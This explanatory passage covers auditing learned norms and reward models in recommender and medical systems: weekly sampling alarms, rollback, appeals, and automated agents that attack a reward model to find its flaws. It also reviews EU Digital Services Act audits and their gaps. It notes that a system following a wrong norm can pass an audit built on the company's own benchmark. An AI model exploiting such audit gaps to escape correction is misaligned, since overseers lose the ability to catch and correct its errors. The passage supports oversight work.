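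Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a complete audit cycle but illustrate it only in a toy world. They propose learning a reward model separately from any policy, so that people can inspect and correct it. The cycle starts by checking how well the model covers the data and how its output changes when one feature of a situation changes. Automated agents then search for flaws, some by attacking the model and others by directing the attacks towards untested regions. The system groups similar flaws so that an expert can judge many at once.

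After each correction, the cycle repeats the attack on the corrected area and tests the model on a library of behaviour known to be good. A person then gives final approval. Designers could easily adopt the library without the rest of the proposal. For example, if they change the norm after a parent complains about one war film, they can rerun every earlier decision the parent approved and check whether the change blocks a history documentary. They would have to remove old cases when the parent's rules change.

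### Alarms, rollback and appeals

After launch, people can label a new random sample of decisions every week. Suppose the operator accepts a violation rate of 0.5% and checks 300 decisions a week, so one or two violations are normal. An alarm set at five violations would go off by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 2%, the alarm would have about a 71% chance of going off in the first week and 92% within two weeks. The weekly sample should also include options that the system excluded, to check whether the norm is too strict.

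Someone has to be able to act on the alarm without asking the team whose success depends on reward. Going back to an older constraint may not restore the older behaviour, because the reward estimates have changed and a forbidden film that used to score too low to be shown may now rank first. Operators should therefore store the constraint, the reward estimates and w together, and practise restoring them. If no stored version is acceptable, a recommender can show only films that the parent has chosen. Rollback can't help a patient who has already received the wrong drug, so for such decisions a doctor should approve doubtful cases beforehand.

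Appeals can uncover errors that random samples miss, particularly errors that affect a few people badly. But people can only appeal decisions they know about. A child won't know that a comedy was left off the screen, and a patient may not know that another drug was available. The system should tell patients or their doctors when the norm has ruled out a treatment, and give parents a list of the films it excludes. The number of appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate, since some people are much more likely to complain than others. Each successful appeal should become a permanent test case.

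Designers should decide before launch who may declare the norm wrong. If a parent says a recommender has misunderstood a household rule, the parent's word is final. A patient may accept that a hospital's system has learned the doctors' rule correctly and still argue that the rule is unfair. More labels from the same doctors can't answer this objection, because they would apply the same rule. The hospital could give the decision to an ethics committee that hears from affected patients, and a court could overrule the committee if the rule is unlawful. The auditor's role is to provide evidence. The company that runs the system shouldn't have the final say, because relaxing a norm often increases the reward the company is trying to maximise.

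### What outside audits of recommenders have found

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Nineteen of them published their first audit reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The law covers recommenders whether or not they use learned norms.

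*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors much of the access that the procedure above needs. They can request data, inspect algorithms, use test environments and question staff. Their conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments or negative. Audited companies must publish the report three months after the audit, according to EUR-Lex.

However, auditors must base their criteria under the regulation on the benchmarks the company uses. If a company's benchmark were its own learned norm, a system that followed a wrong norm perfectly could pass. An auditor who disagreed with the benchmark could add comments, but the conclusion would still be positive. An outside audit of a learned norm therefore needs labels that the company did not provide.

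The DSA requires platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters in plain language and to make it easy to choose between recommender options if there are several. The largest platforms must also offer an option without profiling. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that the first auditors tested these duties very differently. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. Facebook's auditor relied more on documents and a sample change to the recommender. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because it lacked the necessary experts.

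*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditor accepted the platform's method of telling minors from adults without publishing any accuracy figures. TikTok's auditor admitted it couldn't confirm that users' settings had worked throughout the audit period. It gave negative conclusions where it acknowledged such limits, while the auditors of other platforms gave positive ones despite comparable gaps in the evidence. If this pattern continues, auditors will have a reason to keep quiet about what they couldn't test.

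Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also create simulated users, control their behaviour and analyse what the platform shows them. Two simulated users who differ only in age could form the kind of pair described above. Auditors wouldn't need the platform's cooperation, but they couldn't learn from simulated users how much real people lose when a norm is too strict.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 reports and found no negative conclusions on the recommender duties in the second round, down from between 13% and 25% a year earlier. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, notes that platforms still explain too little about how they weight different parameters. However, negative conclusions on whether platforms promptly tell people the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24%.

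The DSA also requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to minors. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), the first audits of these duties mainly checked whether platforms had documented their processes and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Auditors gave no opinion on four providers because the Commission was already investigating them, so the audits were least informative about some of the platforms that most concerned the regulator.

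On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the feed can harm users by repeatedly showing them similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission's investigators found it had not analysed them properly. The finding is not final, and Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that it followed two other preliminary findings against TikTok that year, on addictive design and on the protection of minors.

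Even a clear negative audit conclusion may not change a platform's behaviour. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, and that its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Operators of a system that uses a learned norm should therefore agree before launch on what happens if it fails an audit. For example, they could commit to restoring the last approved version until a new one passes.
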